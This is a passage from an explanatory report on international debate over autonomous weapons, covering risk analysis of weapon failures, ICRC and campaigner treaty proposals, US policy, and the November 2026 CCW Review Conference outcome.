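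Human Rights Watch and the clinic also left their standard unfinished. They accepted that states would "have to agree on a clear and shared definition" of meaningful human control before the concept could be useful. They also wanted commanders to be criminally liable for using a weapon without such control, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. A criminal offence would need a more exact definition than anyone had yet given. Even so, they counted at least 27 states that raised human control at the 2015 talks, up from nine the year before. The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment", which Human Rights Watch thought less likely to ensure that a person could reverse the machine's decision.

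### How the project measured risk

The project's most detailed work on risk concerned lawful weapons that fail. In their February 2015 working paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that an autonomous weapon's risk depends partly on whether it is static or mobile, how large an area it covers, whether it attacks people or objects, and how destructive it is. A year later, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre developed a fuller method for assessing that risk. He set aside law and ethics, assumed that the weapon could fight lawfully under most conditions, and asked how much harm it could do when something went wrong.

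Scharre divided effective control into the ability to predict what the weapon will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. The campaigners had asked for both. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW* (2014) had included predicting the outcome of an attack in meaningful control, and ICRAC had asked for a means of aborting an attack, which is a form of correction. Horowitz and Scharre had dismissed ICRAC's demand as unrealistic for weapons in flight, but Scharre's analysis of risk depends heavily on how soon a human can step in.

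His central measure is "damage potential", the harm that a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. It grows with the size of the warhead, the number of munitions on board, the speed of the attacks, the weapon's reach and the delay before anyone intervenes. Identical weapons run the same software and are likely to share its faults, so a military has to add up the damage potential of every copy in operation.

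In a hypothetical case, a drone carries six missiles, and a software fault makes it mistake civilian air-traffic radars for enemy ones. If a controller must approve each strike and discovers the mistake after the first, the drone destroys one civilian radar. If it is out of contact and selects its own targets, it can destroy six. Ten such autonomous drones can destroy sixty, while ten controllers who warn one another promptly might still limit the total to one. Assuming the controller notices the mistake, the fault would have to occur one-sixtieth as often in the autonomous fleet for the two fleets to do the same harm on average.

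An autonomous drone that returns to base could also start a conflict. Commanders could send it to patrol a tense area before any fighting had begun, and it might attack a legitimate military target at the wrong moment. A Harpy does not pose this danger because nobody can recover it, so launching one is already a decision to use force.

### Accidents and the Patriot

Better engineering would lower these risks, but Scharre did not think it could remove them. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts can interact in ways its designers never foresaw. If the system is also "tightly coupled", each failure sets off the next before anyone has time to respond. Such accidents may be rare, but given enough time they are bound to happen.

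Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a second valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

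Modern weapons are complex enough for the comparison to be fair. Scharre reported that rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Adversaries may also hack weapons, send them false signals or exploit their predictable behavior, which nuclear plant operators seldom have to worry about.

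Scharre drew his main military evidence from the US Patriot batteries used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly performed badly, as it had in many exercises. The Patriot needed a human's approval to fire. The operator gave it, and the Patriot's missile killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

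The second shootdown came on 2 April. The Army had put its Patriots on standby after the first, but one battery showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", without knowing or remembering that it was set to fire automatically. It fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

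These two attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. They were a tiny share of the chances for error, because 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre used this to show how a reassuring safety figure can mislead. A weapon that is safe 99.99 per cent of the time makes one mistake in 10,000 encounters, so it would attack friendly forces hundreds of times over millions of encounters.

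He argued that humans had at least kept the two accidents from becoming a massacre by regaining control of the system and halting it. The conditions behind the first could easily have recurred. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. No unsupervised Patriot fought in Iraq, though, so the claim that one would have killed many more people is plausible but unproven. There is firmer evidence that human approval did not prevent the attack on the Tornado. The operator who gave it was much like the person watching the light bulb. ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate seems more sensible for the Patriot than for a catapult.

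### Does the risk support a ban?

Scharre worried most about strategic stability. He feared a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides would escalate a conflict before their governments understood what was happening. Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 10 per cent in minutes, as competing algorithms reacted to one another faster than people could. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices drop too fast, but no outside authority can stop a war in this way. In 2015 CNAS called for the CCW to work on strategic stability, and Scharre renewed the argument in 2016, asking for international "rules of the road" on autonomy.

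He was willing to accept little of this risk. He thought the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be "quite high", and he doubted that weapons that hunted people would ever meet that standard. Even where an enemy was jamming communications, a human in a nearby vehicle could often approve targets over a short-range link. He made some allowance for drones that had lost contact and needed to defend themselves.

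Scharre also did not expect good safety habits to solve the problem. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and had not lost a submarine certified under it when an admiral testified to Congress in 2003. Scharre thought it would be "effectively impossible" to impose the same discipline on all autonomous weapons in many countries.

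A campaigner could accept nearly all of this and still conclude that states should ban the weapons. Sauer's *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting* (2014) had already warned that they would "interact in ways no one is prepared for" and asked states to consider a ban that might exempt purely defensive systems. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* cites the danger of rapid attacks on friendly forces and the possibility that small autonomous weapons could make surprise attacks on nuclear forces easier. Markoff's (2016) New York Times article on Scharre's findings, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, emphasized that such weapons might prove uncontrollable in the real world.

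Scharre did not conclude, as the campaigners did, that autonomous weapons should be banned. He thought that a country fighting for its existence might reasonably take risks that a safer one would refuse, and he mentioned bans only as one of several ways states had dealt with destabilising weapons. His analysis of accidents shows why a government should hesitate to build autonomous weapons. It doesn't show whether rivals would comply with a treaty, which determines whether the government should also sign one.

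In November 2017, *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (Scharre 2017) still left open whether autonomous targeting would save lives or cause more accidents. That month the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them with explosive charges. Scharre responded in IEEE Spectrum in December. He agreed that the basic technology was within reach, but doubted the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce such drones, that no defence would work, and that terrorists could obtain them and launch huge coordinated attacks. Russell and three co-authors replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that a few people could launch an enormous number of autonomous weapons, because none of them needs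 its own operator, and that a treaty could prevent the mass production that would make such attacks possible.

The two sides had different dangers in mind. Scharre's 2016 report was mostly about weapons that do something their owners never intended. A human who can intervene is a good remedy for that. The drones in the film do what their owners want, so requiring a human to approve each target would help only by limiting how many people one attacker could kill, and only if the attacker obeyed the rule or could not get a weapon that worked without human approval. Scharre was probably right that the film made such an attack look too easy. But he had warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons could spread more widely than nuclear ones, including to states such as North Korea, which makes it harder to be confident that governments would keep them from such attackers.

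## Where did the Red Cross stand, and how have the positions moved since?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect the victims of war, began between the two camps. Like CNAS, it wanted to know how existing weapons worked and did not join the call for a ban, but it did want states to set limits. By 2021 it was asking for a treaty with two prohibitions, and the Campaign had moved towards a similar proposal.

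### From "critical functions" to two prohibitions

In March 2014, two months before the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC held an expert meeting on the subject. It called selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions" and defined a weapon as autonomous if it could perform them without human intervention, regardless of how it moved or how sophisticated its software was. Like CNAS's definition, this covers the Harpy and the supervised missile defences. CNAS used older weapons mainly to show that a definition could be too broad, whereas the ICRC also asked how militaries had kept them under control. Crews had usually aimed them at a narrow class of objects, in a small area, with someone watching.

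In April 2016 the ICRC asked states to set limits on autonomy in the critical functions, but did not yet say what the limits should be. Its later paper on ethics, which L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises, tied the moral problem to predictability. How well people can foresee a weapon's effects depends on its targets, tasks and surroundings, and on the time and space in which it operates. Human control, whether called "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate", therefore required constraints on autonomy.

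The ICRC spelled out those constraints in May 2021. It recommended binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example allowing them only where no civilians are present. Users would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

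Most of these items correspond to something the CNAS project had used to assess risk:

| Feature of the weapon | ICRC (2021) | CNAS project (2015–16) | Campaign's original demand (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Prohibit | A main source of risk, but no prohibition proposed | Prohibit, if fully autonomous |
| Attacks on people | Prohibit | Scharre doubted that military need would ever justify them | Prohibit, if fully autonomous |
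| Attacks on military objects | Allow within limits | Possibly acceptable where the need is high | Prohibit, apart from existing missile defences |
| Area, duration and scale of force | Limit by law | Factors in how much harm a failure could do | No exemption for small areas or short missions |
| Human supervision | Require, with a means of deactivation | Reduces the harm from a failure | Real supervision takes a weapon outside the ban |

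The two organisations evidently agreed on much of what makes an autonomous weapon dangerous, but differed over whether to turn the risk factors into law. The ICRC also gave weight to a moral objection on which the project had taken no side. In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed for a treaty (Spoljaric, 2025, *Preserving human control over the use of force*). Their appeal described the targeting of humans by machines as a "moral line", according to *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The ICRC's position has hardly changed since. In March 2024 its *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* repeated the same two prohibitions, with restrictions on everything else.

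Both prohibitions have gaps. The one on targeting people covers weapons that "directly target human beings", according to an explanation reported by Al-Monitor (2026). A machine could still select and destroy a radar station or warship with its crew inside. Someone who objects to machines deciding who dies will find that exception hard to accept.

The prohibition on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold for how much uncertainty is acceptable, because if Scharre was right about accidents, nobody can fully predict how a complex weapon will behave. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) supported draft clauses that would require testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and make targeting functions "adequately predictable and reliable". Such testing would help a defence ministry look for unpredictable behaviour, but states would still have to agree on what counts as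 adequate.

### The Campaign moves from one ban to a combined treaty

In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots still wanted a single prohibition. In *Support grows for new international law on killer robots*, it asked CCW states to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2018 and conclude a protocol containing the ban by the end of 2019.

By June 2019 the emphasis had shifted to human control, and the ban followed from it. Human Rights Watch (2019) urged CCW delegates to negotiate a treaty that would require meaningful human control and "thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons". That November the Campaign published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which combined a general duty to maintain meaningful human control with prohibitions and positive obligations (things states must do). Article 36 proposed a similar structure in *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*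 (2020).

Human Rights Watch (2022) described the resulting treaty in three parts:

- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control;
- a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people;
- regulations on all other autonomous weapons, to ensure that humans keep meaningful control of them.

The Campaign and Article 36 started from a very broad category, weapons that use sensors to select targets and apply force. The Campaign thought a narrow definition could let dangerous weapons escape the treaty. Starting with a broad category resolves much of CNAS's complaint about definitions. A weapon can be autonomous and still legal, so negotiators no longer have to separate every acceptable weapon from every unacceptable one before they begin. Gubrud had proposed a similar approach in 2015, with a wide definition followed by a list of exemptions.

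The new design is more lenient on the Harpy than a total ban would be. Because the Harpy attacks radars, a state might lawfully keep it if its users limited the search area and flight time enough to retain meaningful control. The design is stricter on missile defences, which the Campaign had once promised to leave alone and which would now be regulated. It also relies even more on the phrase "meaningful human control", which would now determine both which weapons are illegal and how armies may use the others. As the dispute over the catapult showed, supporters of the phrase can disagree a great deal about what it requires.

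By November 2025 Stop Killer Robots, as the Campaign now calls itself, described a "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations" as common ground among states. It had also stopped presenting the treaty as preemptive. In an August 2026 paper, it gave the arrival of autonomous weapons on the battlefield as a reason for urgency (Stop Killer Robots 2026).

The campaigners were less consistent about where to negotiate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch warned that states keen to negotiate would "move down another path" if the CCW did nothing. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called the December 2021 Review Conference a "final chance" for the CCW to prove itself an appropriate forum, but the conference still did not launch negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch judged a treaty unlikely to come out of the CCW, because its members lacked a common purpose, decided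 by consensus, set no deadlines and threatened to shut others out. Yet in 2026 both organisations again asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate, this time with a draft text under discussion.

### What became of the project's authors?

Scharre and Horowitz continued to write about these weapons, but their later views are their own, not the project's. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre considered several limits: a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, "rules of the road" to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and a general principle about human judgment in war. He doubted that a complete ban would succeed, because states that feared cheating would want the weapons themselves. He thought a ban on antipersonnel weapons was more achievable, because machine speed matters most for stopping missiles and armies would lose less by keeping a human in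 charge of attacks on people.

This came close to one of the prohibitions the ICRC would request three years later, though Scharre reached it largely by asking what states might agree to. He developed that approach with Megan Lamberth in a CNAS report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argued that the success of arms control depends on whether a limit is workable and whether states want it once they weigh the weapon's military value against how horrible people find it. By these criteria, a ban on all military uses of artificial intelligence is probably infeasible, but narrower agreements might succeed. The ICRC's proposals fit this advice fairly well, but compliance would be hard to verify because an inspector can't tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for a human to approve the target.

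Horowitz entered government in 2022 as head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which worked on the new version of Directive 3000.09. The department issued the new version on 25 January 2023. It kept the central rule on human judgment and the senior review of most autonomous weapons, but the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman as a reviewer. It also added a working group to support the reviewers and incorporated the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

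One change in the 2023 version let more weapons skip senior review. It extended the exemption for supervised defences to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, but still only if they target equipment. Outside the exemptions, officials may approve any kind of autonomous weapon that passes the reviews, including one that targets people, which the ICRC would make illegal. The American system is therefore still closer to the project's case-by-case assessment of risk than to either of the treaty proposals.

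By March 2026 Horowitz was outside government again. That month he gave the example of the missile and the school. The directive treats that missile as semi-autonomous, so his example is a fair warning that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not remove the dangers of automated targeting.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to develop a "set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Two years later 39 members jointly said the chair's draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations, and the ICRC (2025) agreed. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. By then 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls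 for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The treaty's supporters largely agreed on what they wanted from the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In June the ICRC (2026) had asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. In an August working paper, it called the experts' text a "strong and sufficient basis" for those negotiations, although it wanted several critical additions. That month the ICRC and the UN said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

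In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch had already requested a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Four days before the opening, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The Campaign said in its August paper that "nothing less" than a move to treaty negotiations was acceptable.

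On the first day, Guterres urged delegates to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda the same day in a dispute over observers' rights. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that some formal meetings had to be cancelled because of Russia's objections to the rules of procedure.

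At the mid-point, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge put the figure at around 100. The rise from 76 in September is probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier number was for states that wanted to move to negotiations, and a government can favour a treaty in principle without wanting to start negotiating it now. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

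The United States, Russia and Israel opposed adopting binding rules within a short time. Farge reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and campaigners quoted by the Associated Press blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the United States for the failure as well.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Julian Thöni of Switzerland, said the 128 members had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members compromised on "elaborate". Reuters and the Associated Press confirm that states made no commitment to binding rules.

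This goes slightly further than the experts' earlier task, which was to develop elements of an instrument. States have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate. If it does, the two-tier structure will survive, though its supporters have not yet won the legal force they wanted for it.

The Campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) took the issue of human control to the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war*.

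Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. In August, the Campaign had described another route, under Article 8 of the convention. Any state can propose a protocol in writing, and if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 members that supported negotiations in September would be enough if nearly all of them were also willing to proceed despite objections from the major military powers.
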